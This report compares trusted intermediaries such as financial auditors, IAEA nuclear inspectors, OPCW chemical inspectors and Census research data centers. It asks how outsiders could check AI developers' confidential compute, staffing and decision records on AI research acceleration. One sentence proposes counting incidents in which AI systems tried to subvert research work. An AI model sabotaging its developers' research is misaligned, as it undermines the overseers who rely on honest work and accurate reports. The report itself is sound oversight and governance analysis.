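# Trusted intermediaries for confidential industry data: precedents for auditing AI developers

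## Why AI developers' raw data might need an intermediary

A trusted intermediary is a body that examines an organisation's confidential records and reports its conclusions to people who are not allowed to see them. Such bodies are common outside the AI industry. Financial auditors read a company's ledgers and give shareholders an opinion on its accounts. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check how much nuclear material a country holds without publishing how its plants work. Government statistical agencies let approved researchers analyse confidential records of individual firms, then release only results that do not reveal any single firm's figures. During 2025 and 2026, a few outside organisations began similar work inside the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, with much less law and established practice to guide them.

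The data holder is the state, firm or AI developer whose records the intermediary examines. The relying party is whoever acts on the intermediary's conclusions, such as a regulator, an investor or a member of the public. Raw data means the underlying records (logs of computing jobs, payroll, invoices, experimental results) rather than the data holder's summary of them.

### A speed-up that outsiders cannot check

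AI developers now publish figures for how much AI speeds up their own work. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Claude developer Anthropic, reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on the company's research teams, in which the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic added that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that it expected the true gain in March to be somewhat below the fourfold estimate.

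Neither number measures AI research acceleration, which is how much faster a developer improves its models because AI does part of the research. A researcher who codes four times faster still waits just as long for a training run to finish, and may be testing a bad idea. Yet Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, bases its threshold on acceleration: AI would have to compress "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" (quoted in Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*). Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a substantial speed-up from AI that still fell short of a doubling, but a private version expressed less certainty, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Someone with only the public version could not tell whether AI was speeding up progress by a factor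 of 1.5 or 2.1.

Suppose a developer's models improve twice as fast this year as last. The developer may have bought more compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. It may also have hired more researchers, or its researchers may have had a lucky year. AI's contribution to the speedup is whatever these factors don't explain, and estimating it requires records of compute, staffing and experiments. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of the jump in capability that came with Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute estimates for recent Anthropic models, so it could not determine whether unusually heavy use of compute explained the jump. Between August and October 2026, however, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, review training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, as Lorica (2026) describes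 in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

Publishing the records would let anyone do the calculation, but it would also create risks. Compute figures would show rivals what a developer can afford and how much research it gets out of its machines. A list of the actions that AI systems may take without human approval could point an attacker to weak spots. Chan and colleagues note both risks. Publication could also harm the public by speeding up AI development. If the records explain how one developer made its research faster, others can copy the method, so people who worry about the pace of AI also have reason to want it kept secret.

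### Trust from two directions

An intermediary can get around this if the data holder trusts it not to leak the data and the party relying on its findings trusts it to discover the truth and report it. An honest intermediary may still lack the skill or access to notice a false record, and a skilled one may keep quiet to protect its next contract.

Many measures that reassure developers their data is safe make it harder for outsiders to trust the findings. One is a redaction right, a data holder's contractual power to remove information from a published report. Anthropic held one over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and used it to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". This protected the secrets, but readers had to take METR's judgement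 largely on faith. A developer will also open its logs more readily to people it has picked, or to former employees who know its systems, but a regulator will question the independence of such people. Short visits with no copying of files limit both what can leak and what an inspector can find.

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) warn in *When AI Builds AI* that strict disclosure requirements could make companies more guarded, for example by giving their legal teams more say over what they share. Their report records a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, with participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Some participants with government experience praised the companies' willingness to share information informally, which is a reason to keep some channels informal. But informal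 sharing is a weaker basis for public trust, because it lasts only as long as both sides want it to.

Some safeguards have little downside for either side. For example, a criminal penalty for inspectors who sell trade secrets reassures the data holder without disadvantaging the relying party, as long as the penalty can't be used against an inspector who reports that a claim is false.

### What the records would show

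Some records warrant more secrecy than others. Chan and colleagues, most of them at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposed fourteen metrics for the automation of AI research and development (R&D) and rated how sensitive each would be. Four correspond most closely to the compute, staffing and decision records that an intermediary would want to see.

| Metric | What a developer would record | What would suggest more automation | Sensitivity |
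|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of compute | Compute spent on each stage of training, on evaluation, on experiments, on the company's own use of its models and on service to customers | A shift towards internal use, especially relative to customers' use | High |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Researchers' survey answers about AI's part in launching training runs, dividing compute between teams and deploying models | Greater AI involvement | High |
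| Headcount and performance of researchers | Number and seniority of researchers by team, with measures such as salaries or compute budgets standing in for performance | Fewer researchers, or a widening gap between the strongest and the rest | Moderate to high |
| Capital share of R&D spending | Compute costs as a percentage of all R&D spending | A rising share | Moderate |

The compute record is probably the most valuable of the four. Developers already track compute closely to manage costs and plan large training runs, so they would mainly need to sort jobs into categories. The comparison between internal and customer use matters because a growing company will increase both, and only a shift towards internal use suggests that AI is doing more of the research. But developers guard these figures. Many leading companies stopped disclosing the compute used for pre-training, the first and usually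 largest stage of training, in 2024, though the European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure.

Survey answers about decisions have a high rating because they would expose strategy. They are also less reliable evidence, because judging how crucial an AI system was to a decision is subjective, and researchers may prefer to play down its role to protect their own reputations.

Headcount is already partly public, since anyone can count profiles on LinkedIn, but salaries and team objectives are sensitive. Headcount is also an ambiguous sign of automation. It may rise even as AI automates some work, because while some essential task still needs a person, AI may make each researcher more valuable and the company may hire more of them. A fall in headcount could mean automation or a funding problem.

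Capital share is a simple fraction:

capital share = (compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending) × 100

A developer that spent $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on salaries and everything else would have a capital share of 75%. If the share rose to 80% the next year, the cause might be AI taking over work from people, higher chip prices, or the start of one very large training run. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the capital share together with the distribution of compute, which would at least separate spending on training from spending on the use of finished models.

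The ratings are expert judgements; Chan and colleagues did not measure how much a leak would harm a company. Of the fourteen items, staff estimates of their own productivity rate low because they are subjective and a competitor would learn little from them. Scores on public benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI capability, also rate low, and companies publish them readily. So the evidence that developers can most easily release is mostly not the evidence that would settle the question, and an intermediary is useful because it can get access to the rest.

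### Why voluntary releases fall short

Toner and colleagues found that outsiders' evidence on the automation of AI research was "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". They gave three reasons. Companies have little incentive to spend resources on collecting the information, the information they do collect may be commercially sensitive, and they may share it selectively, for instance to support a story that attracts investors. The new transparency rules that the workshop report considered, chiefly the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI and California's SB 53, do little to improve the evidence on this subject.

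AI developers have shared more information since the workshop. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information, including trends in their pace of progress, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot let one outside body see more than it had before, but it does not oblige the companies to take part in another.

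Selective release may bias the evidence in either direction, which would make it hard for readers to correct for. A company courting investors has reason to make AI's contribution look large. But Chan and colleagues note that developers, who would collect most of the metrics themselves, could also understate automation for fear of government intervention. One company might face both pressures at once. Chan and colleagues propose having independent third parties corroborate the results, or having an outside organisation collect the data under a standard protocol.

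Even a company acting in good faith can make mistakes or use weak methods, which is another reason for an outsider to check the data behind its summary. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, using some non-public material, and found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. METR also criticized the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. It agreed with the report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, partly because of evidence that had appeared since, but judged that the report's own evidence was not enough to establish this.

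Chan and colleagues also recommend that governments develop systems for developers to report confidentially, potentially with the data published as industry-wide aggregates. They suggest covering compute distribution, capital share, AI use in high-stakes decisions and the number of incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research work. Aggregates would protect sensitive data well, but they have two weaknesses. First, there are few leading developers, so a total can reveal individual figures. If two companies contribute, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's, and if one company runs most of the compute, the total is nearly that company's figure. Second, the aggregates may be inaccurate. If every developer understates its internal use of AI by a third, the industry total will also be a third too low, and adding the figures together will not expose the error. Companies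 may also classify their computing jobs differently, which would make the total meaningless even if every figure were honest.

### Three jobs under one name

The word "intermediary" covers at least three kinds of work, and arguments about AI oversight often slide between them.

Verification means checking one organisation's claim against its records. If a developer says that AI has not yet doubled the pace of its research, the verifier needs deep access to that developer and an agreed way to measure the pace. Financial auditors can rely on accounting standards, but there are no equally settled standards for measuring AI research acceleration. A body such as METR, which assesses a developer under an agreement, is therefore better called an "outside evaluator" than an "auditor".

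A statistical body asks many organisations the same questions and publishes results about the group without judging any individual organisation. It needs common definitions and candid answers, and it commonly gets candid answers by promising that nobody will use them to regulate or punish the contributor. The industry-wide aggregates that Chan and colleagues favour are this kind of result.

Supervisors such as bank examiners monitor firms continuously, through repeat visits or a permanent presence, and can demand changes when they find a problem. The case for supervising AI developers rests on speed. Chan and colleagues concede that many of the proposed metrics lag behind events, so by the time a yearly figure looks alarming, there may be little time left to act. But the power to demand changes is hard to reconcile with the promise that statistical agencies rely on, that answers won't be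 used against the firms that give them. A developer has less reason to be frank with a body that may use its answers against it. A government that wants both supervision and statistics may need to separate the two, at least legally.

Nuclear inspection, financial auditing and the other precedents mix these jobs in different proportions, which makes a straight ranking of them useless. They can be compared on six questions:

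1. Who appoints and pays the intermediary? Independence means freedom from money, jobs, ties or permissions that the data holder controls, and a body that the data holder can replace does not fully have it.
2. What gives the intermediary its right of access? A treaty, a statute and a private contract all open doors, but a contract usually opens only the doors that the data holder agreed to.
3. What independent evidence checks the records? Payroll or job logs can be incomplete or false, so it matters whether the intermediary can compare them with something the data holder did not produce, such as a supplier's invoices or a meter reading.
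4. What punishes a leak? The answer may be prison, a lawsuit, the loss of a licence or only a damaged reputation.
5. What may the intermediary publish, and who has the last word on the text?
6. What follows if the data holder refuses? Where nothing follows, the data holder decides each time how much the intermediary will see.

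## Nuclear inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based organisation in the United Nations system, checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It calls these checks safeguards. The data holders are states, and the main relying parties are other states, which want to know whether a rival is building a bomb but have no right to inspect its plants themselves. Most of the work is routine. The IAEA (2025) reported more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024.

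### What a state signs

A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. The template for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The agreements require the state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, and they give the agency both the right and the obligation to apply them. But safeguards do not cover uranium mining, and a state may withdraw material from them for a military use that the treaty permits, such as submarine fuel, without telling the agency anything classified about that use.

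A member state and the agency each pay their own inspection costs, and all member states fund the agency, so an inspected state cannot replace it with a more lenient inspector. The safeguards agreement lasts as long as the state remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

On routine visits, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" in a plant and examine only specified records. If the agency finds the state's information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection, but it needs the state's agreement to go beyond the usual places. Disputes go to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors, which can call on the state to act without delay. If the board finds that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, it can report the state to the UN Security Council.

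The Additional Protocol, whose model text is INFCIRC/540 of 1997, requires states to provide more information and gives inspectors more access. The version for European Union states, the IAEA's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (1998), follows the model closely. A state must describe every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its exports of certain equipment, its plans for the next ten years, and fuel research that involves no nuclear material. It updates most of this by 15 May each year. Inspectors may go to any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They may also ask to take environmental samples at a place elsewhere in the country that the agency chooses, though a state that cannot provide access may offer a neighbouring location or another way to meet the request.

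Even under the Protocol, the agency may not check the declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and it must normally let the state explain an inconsistency before it asks for access. Neither agreement grants as much access as the agency's founding Statute, which provides for access at all times to all places, data and people.

### One inspection cycle

The cycle begins before any nuclear material arrives, when the state sends the agency design information for a new plant, including its layout, the route that material will take and how the operator will measure it. The agency uses this information to divide the plant into material balance areas, zones small enough for inspectors to measure everything that enters and leaves.

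The state must also approve each inspector. The agency's director general sends the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality, qualifications and grade, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. The state may withdraw its acceptance later, and the agency must then propose someone else. Only repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the board. Under the Additional Protocol, an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months. A state can still remove inspectors who know its plants well, one at a time, without openly refusing inspection.

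Once the plant is running, the operator records each movement of material and the state reports it to the agency within 30 days of the end of the month. After each physical stocktake, the state sends a full material balance. Inspectors check these reports against the plant's records, and the records against the material. They count and weigh items, measure radiation, watch the operator calibrate instruments and take duplicate samples. They may use their own instruments, but they may not operate the plant or direct its staff. State officials may accompany them but may not delay them. The agency gives plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% at least 24 hours' notice of a routine visit and most others a week, but it may make some visits without notice.

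INFCIRC/153 also caps the amount of inspection. For a plutonium plant, the yearly maximum is 30 × √E inspector-days, where E is the larger of the plant's stock and its annual throughput, in kilograms. A plant with a throughput of 800 kg could receive up to about 850 inspector-days a year, nearly the full-time work of three inspectors.

Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal on a container or door carries marks that are hard to copy, so an inspector can tell whether anyone has opened or replaced the seal. An older IAEA paper also lists monitors for movement, radiation and reactor power. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, because enrichment and reprocessing leave microscopic particles that cleaning rarely removes completely. The agency sends these swipe samples to its own laboratories and to partner laboratories in several countries, under codes that hide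 their origin. The codes make it harder for a foreign laboratory to learn another country's secrets and for a biased analyst to favour one country.

About once a year, the agency draws a conclusion about each state. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the three kinds of information it uses: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and other sources such as news, satellite images and tips from other governments. The agency checks each kind against the others. For 2024, it reached its strongest finding, that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, for 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. For 61 others, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it had not finished looking for undeclared material and activities.

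### How much a material balance can detect

Accounting is the core of safeguards. A material balance compares what a plant should contain with what inspectors and operators measure there:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and measures 122 kg at the end. The balance is 120 + 800 − 790 − 122 = 8 kg. A thief may have taken the 8 kg, it may be stuck to the inside of pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong.

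The agency's "significant quantity" of plutonium is 8 kg, roughly the amount from which a state could make one nuclear explosive. If the plant measures its 800 kg with an error of 1%, the balance has a standard error of 8 kg, or one significant quantity. To keep false alarms down to 5%, the inspectors would set the alarm level 1.645 standard errors above zero, at about 13 kg. A loss would have to be about 26 kg, or 3.29 standard errors, for the balance to exceed that level 95% of the time.

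| Plutonium missing | Chance that the balance raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 kg | 5% |
| 8 kg | 26% |
| 13 kg | 49% |
| 20 kg | 80% |
| 26 kg | 95% |

So the balance alone would miss the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium about three times in four. To detect an 8 kg loss with 95% probability and the same false-alarm rate, the plant would have to cut its measurement error from 1% to 0.3%.

More frequent balances might help, depending on the kind of error. With a balance every month on a twelfth of the throughput, each month's standard error would be about 0.67 kg. If the monthly errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the error for the whole year would be only 2.3 kg, small enough to detect a loss of 8 kg. But a miscalibrated scale errs in the same direction every month, and twelve such errors add up to the original error of 8 kg. This can conceal the theft of a little material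 each month. A balance of computing time would have the same problem, because a developer might misclassify the same jobs every month.

INFCIRC/153 pairs accounting with containment and surveillance, meaning seals, locks, walls and cameras. If an inspector has measured a container and its seal is intact a year later, the contents do not need to be measured again, and the error on that container does not grow. A camera can also record someone removing a flask too small to show up in the balance. The agency calls an unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". Cameras cannot measure the amount of plutonium, however, and they cover only the places where inspectors have installed them. If the record is broken, the agency has to locate the material and measure it again, which may not be possible.

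### Keeping the secrets

INFCIRC/153 bars the agency from publishing information from its inspections or passing it to any state, organisation or person. The agency may give specific information to the Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their work, but only as far as the job requires. Even summary figures on a country's nuclear material can be published only if the board decides to do so and the states concerned agree.

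Other rules limit what the agency learns. It may ask only for the minimum information it needs. A state can insist that inspectors read especially sensitive designs on the state's premises, as long as the documents remain available for them to re-examine there. The state can also ask for a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive process. Inspectors then measure the nuclear material entering and leaving that step and need not study how the process works.

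Article 7 of the Additional Protocol allows managed access, under which a state may, for example, cover equipment or restrict an inspector's route to protect trade secrets, meet safety rules or stop the spread of weapons know-how. The state may not use these limits to prevent the agency from giving credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared material or activity. If an inspector cannot look into a room, the state and the agency have to find another way to answer the inspector's question, perhaps by taking a swipe sample from the doorway. The United States planned such protections for its own sites. The document that sent the Protocol to the Senate, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), came with an explicitly incomplete list of measures for protecting sensitive information.

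Article 15 requires the agency to keep a "stringent regime" against leaks. The regime must cover how information is handled, the staff's conditions of employment and the procedure after a breach, and the board approves and periodically reviews it. The need for stronger rules grew as inspectors gained more access. In a statement that the Acronym Institute reproduces, the IAEA acknowledged that the new measures were sensitive and said it was updating its protection of industrial secrets. The agency's Statute separately forbids staff to disclose such secrets or to take instructions from any government. The agency can discipline or dismiss an employee who leaks but cannot imprison one, so its penalties are weaker than those in many national laws.

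The public sees little of the evidence. Each year the secretariat details its findings and difficulties in a Safeguards Implementation Report for member governments. The public receives the Safeguards Statement, which gives the conclusions by type of agreement, with some background and a summary. For example, a reader can learn that Morocco received the strongest conclusion for the first time for 2024, but cannot inspect the measurements that support it.

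This resembles the position of readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic, except that the inspected state has no contractual right to edit what the agency tells the board. Other governments can therefore learn of a problem that the state would prefer to hide, even when the public cannot. The state can still explain itself before the agency draws a conclusion, and it can block publication of figures on its material.

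### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in the 1980s, and inspectors regularly checked its declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA teams working with the United Nations discovered a large secret weapons programme, as the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* recounts. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

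The inspectors in Iraq were checking whether the country's declarations were correct. More accurate measurements would not have exposed Iraq's hidden nuclear programme, because a material balance cannot reveal material that was never recorded. Detecting a hidden programme requires a separate search for signs of undeclared activity, such as odd purchases, unexplained buildings or uranium particles where there should be none. The IAEA learned this from Iraq and from North Korea, where inspectors had found inconsistencies in the country's first declaration.

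The reform effort, called Programme 93+2, sorted new measures into those the agency could use under existing agreements and those that needed new legal authority. According to the IAEA, the board discussed a second draft of the model protocol in March 1996 and asked the secretariat to consider all the comments and consult further. A committee then negotiated the text in 1996 and 1997. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) documents the disputes in those negotiations. The board approved the model protocol in May 1997, six years after the discovery in Iraq.

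Each state could still decide whether to sign the Additional Protocol. In 2024, 45 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements did not have one in force. States accepted wider inspections partly because they had negotiated limits on them, and those limits also reduce what the agency can find.

### The UN inspectorate and American intelligence

The worst breach of trust in Iraq involved the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) rather than the IAEA. The Security Council created UNSCOM in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA kept responsibility for the nuclear programme. UNSCOM depended heavily on experts lent by governments, and on those governments' intelligence, aircraft and equipment.

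In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's presence and monitoring equipment to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, including traffic unrelated to the commission's task. Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying, and many outsiders had dismissed this as an excuse for obstructing inspections. Iraq had been obstructing them, but its accusation also had substance. UNSCOM never returned to Iraq, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a body whose inspectors were UN employees.

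An inspectorate needs outside information to find what a data holder hides, and intelligence agencies have much of the best information. UNSCOM ran into difficulty because those who helped it had their own reasons to be in Iraq. Accepting tips from a government is safer for an inspectorate than letting that government supply its staff and run its equipment. Auditors on loan from a rival company or an intelligence agency would create a similar problem inside an AI developer.

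### Iran's complaints and the loss of access

Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, similarly accused the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, of passing information to Iran's enemies. Nine days later Iran's foreign ministry complained that Western media repeatedly receive the agency's reports before their official release, according to *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

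The complaint about the reports has an obvious basis, because news agencies routinely quote new IAEA reports on Iran on the day they are circulated. These reports, among them *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), are marked "For official use only". The leaks show that the IAEA cannot guarantee the secrecy of anything it tells its members, however careful its own staff are. They do not show that Grossi or the inspectors are the source, since the reports go to many governments, and they do not show that raw inspection records have leaked.

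In May 2025 two experienced inspectors accidentally took papers with design information about Fordow, Iran's underground enrichment plant, to Vienna. The agency promptly returned the papers and gave assurances that they had not been compromised, but Iran withdrew the inspectors' authorisation in August, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank critical of Iran's government. The incident shows why the rules let a state keep sensitive designs on its own premises.

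The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) reports that the IAEA found conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained the agency's highly confidential documents, including questions for upcoming inspections. A state that knows the questions in advance can prepare false answers or clean up a site. An intermediary therefore has to keep its own plans from the data holder, in addition to protecting the data holder's secrets.

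On 12 June 2025 the board declared Iran in breach of its obligations for the first time in 20 years, citing undeclared nuclear material and activities (George and DeYoung, *Iran not complying with nuclear obligations, UN watchdog says*). The next day Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States later joined the attacks. The agency stopped its verification work and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety (IAEA, 2025).

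Just before the attacks, Iran held an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, close to weapons grade. That stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the agency defines as a significant quantity for highly enriched uranium. Agency guidelines call for a check on such material every month, as Murphy (2025) noted in *Checking Iran's enriched uranium stock is long overdue, IAEA report says*.

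Attempts to restore access have repeatedly failed:

- In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections. By November Iran had admitted inspectors to almost all the undamaged facilities, according to a statement by the IAEA (2025), but had not reported on the damaged ones.
- The board then passed a resolution urging full cooperation, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement in response, as Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, describes.
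- In February 2026 Iran told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of the threats and attacks against it, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. A new war broke out at the end of that month and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities.
- In June 2026, after the two sides had signed a memorandum on ending the war, Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, as Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported.
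- In August, Eslami ruled out visits to the damaged sites until there was an approved protocol for inspection under wartime conditions, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

By November 2026, inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed in June 2025. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the bombing began, or whether the plant held any nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany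 told the board that the agency had been without continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half.

Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, but reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to resume safeguards when conditions allow, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The four Western governments, two of which have forces or allies central to the dispute, answered that no technical reason prevents inspectors from returning. Both positions can be partly right. A state that expects more bombing has a real reason to hide the location of its surviving material, and so does a state that wants to build a weapon. The agency cannot tell which reason Iran has without the access that Iran refuses.

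Iran's case also shows that a legal right of access can do little when the data holder is willing to accept the consequences of refusal. The board can declare a breach and refer a state to the Security Council, but it cannot force the state to admit inspectors, and its resolution of November 2025 led to the loss of an agreement between Iran and the agency. The agency could still report the gap in verification. Governments therefore know that nobody has verified the stock since June 2025, which is more useful than an outdated reassurance left uncorrected.

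### Chemical inspectors in private plants

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, has a task closer to inspecting AI companies than the IAEA's. It enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, and many of the plants it visits belong to private firms that make pesticides, plastics or medicines. These firms worried that inspectors would carry away recipes and customer lists. Industry associations advised governments during the negotiations, and companies hosted trial inspections.

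The Chemical Weapons Convention has an *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, with rules on handling information, on staff, on protecting sensitive installations during visits, and on breaches. The annex spells out procedures, whereas the IAEA's INFCIRC/153 mostly states a general duty. Each employee signs a personal secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after the job ends. The director-general must investigate an alleged breach and punish responsible staff, and in a serious case may waive an employee's immunity so that a court can hear the matter. A special commission considers disputes that involve a state. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons accepts no liability for leaks by its staff, so a firm that loses a trade secret cannot recover the loss from it.

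The Chemical Weapons Convention is also more specific about managed access. A state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at short notice. During the inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to choose a random selection of buildings instead of touring them all. It may also restrict chemical analysis to whether a sample contains a listed chemical or its breakdown products, so that inspectors can check for weapons without learning the product's formula.

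These challenge rules have barely been tested against a determined cheat. States held practice exercises, but none requested a real challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The routine visits to industry are better evidence that companies will tolerate inspectors when the rules are precise and apply to their competitors too.

### What the IAEA's tools could do for AI

In a study that appeared at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Krawec looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, covering both model development and compute. Krawec judged each tool's technical difficulty, the institutions it would need, the willingness of the parties and the time it would take. The study does not enter the debate over whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

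| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System, a database of public information about nuclear programmes | A public database of model releases, papers, patents, leaks and hardware shipments | High: researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme, for information beyond a state's legal duties | Extra disclosures by developers on compute, incidents and outside audits | Medium: it depends on the companies' goodwill |
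| Physical Inventory Listing, an itemised list of nuclear material at a facility | A confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data center | Low: it needs a central body with power to demand it |

Software searches for nuclear keywords, adds new items to the agency's database twice a day, and tags each by country, facility and likely relevance. Analysts each spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding the items by hand. A similar database on AI developers would cost little and could expose contradictions between a company's public statements.

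But the ratings are one researcher's judgement, and they measure how easily somebody could introduce a tool, not how much it would reveal. The most feasible of the three tools would contain only information that is already public, while the least feasible would reach the raw data that developers keep secret. Even a complete hardware list would not show what the chips had been doing, so an inspector would also need job logs.

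The low rating also depends on the assumption that the lists would go to an international authority. A single developer could agree to show its inventory to an outside evaluator much sooner, but such a contract would lack the agency's legal standing. Krawec's general advice is to combine public information, voluntary disclosures and third-party measurements, so that each can expose errors in the others.

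## Government research data centers for confidential business records

The US Census Bureau collects confidential reports from millions of businesses. It assumes that most firms will answer truthfully as long as their answers cannot hurt them, so it concentrates on protecting the answers. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, have to allow for the possibility that a state is lying. The bureau publishes statistics from the reports and also lets outside researchers analyse the individual records in Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, which are secure rooms mostly on university campuses and in Federal Reserve Banks. The firms are the data holders, the bureau is the intermediary, and the researchers work under the bureau's oath and rules.

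In 2015, the network had 20 centers, about 700 researchers and more than 200 projects (Census Bureau, 2015). By February 2026 it had 37 centers, according to the Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*. An undated Census Bureau list of locations has 40.

### One project from proposal to results

To find out whether factories that buy robots end up with fewer workers, an economist needs data from individual factories, because public tables show only industry totals.

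A researcher must first submit a proposal. The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, revised in June 2026, sets out what reviewers look for. The purpose must be statistical, which excludes commercial, regulatory and enforcement uses. Public data must be insufficient to answer the research question, and the project must not damage public trust in the bureau. The researcher must also promise at least one of thirteen kinds of benefit to the bureau. For example, the economist might offer to test how well factories understand the survey's question about robots.

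Outside research must by law benefit the Census Bureau, because the bureau may swear in outsiders only to help with its own work. The bureau's *Partner and Collaborating Agencies* explains that errors in definitions, coding and editing become evident only when somebody analyses the records. Researchers therefore also test the bureau's data for free in return for access.

The bureau takes at most 12 weeks to decide. Other owners of the data may need longer. Approval is expected to take 12 to 24 weeks, or more if a state government has to agree, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025).

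The background check usually comes after approval. The economist gives fingerprints, lists past homes, jobs and foreign travel, and sits for an interview. Applicants must have lived in the United States for three of the past five years and belong to an American institution. The bureau advises them to allow at least three to four months for the check. A project that needs all twelve weeks of review would therefore start about six or seven months after the application.

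Successful applicants swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality and receive "Special Sworn Status", which makes them subject to the same criminal penalties as the bureau's employees. Even well-qualified applicants have no right to this status.

*The Researcher Handbook* (Census Bureau, 2026) describes how an economist works in the secure room. The economist uses a terminal without a hard drive, and the records stay on the bureau's servers. The room has no internet access, and the economist may not bring in a laptop or memory stick or take out handwritten notes. Telling a co-author outside the room that an effect was positive would break the rules. Browsing the records out of curiosity is illegal. Some experienced researchers may work remotely, but not with tax data, which many business projects need.

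To publish a result, the economist submits it with a memo and counts of the firms behind each number. The center's administrator checks the request and passes it to a disclosure avoidance officer. The process takes about six weeks, or longer if the request is risky enough to go to the bureau's Disclosure Review Board. A researcher who needs to report only the sign and statistical significance of effects gets a faster answer.

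The reviewers check that the output is within the project's scope and reveals nothing about an individual firm. They do not certify that the economist's findings are correct, and the published paper must carry a disclaimer that its views are not the bureau's. The firms take no part in the review, whereas Anthropic could remove passages from METR's assessment of its research speed.

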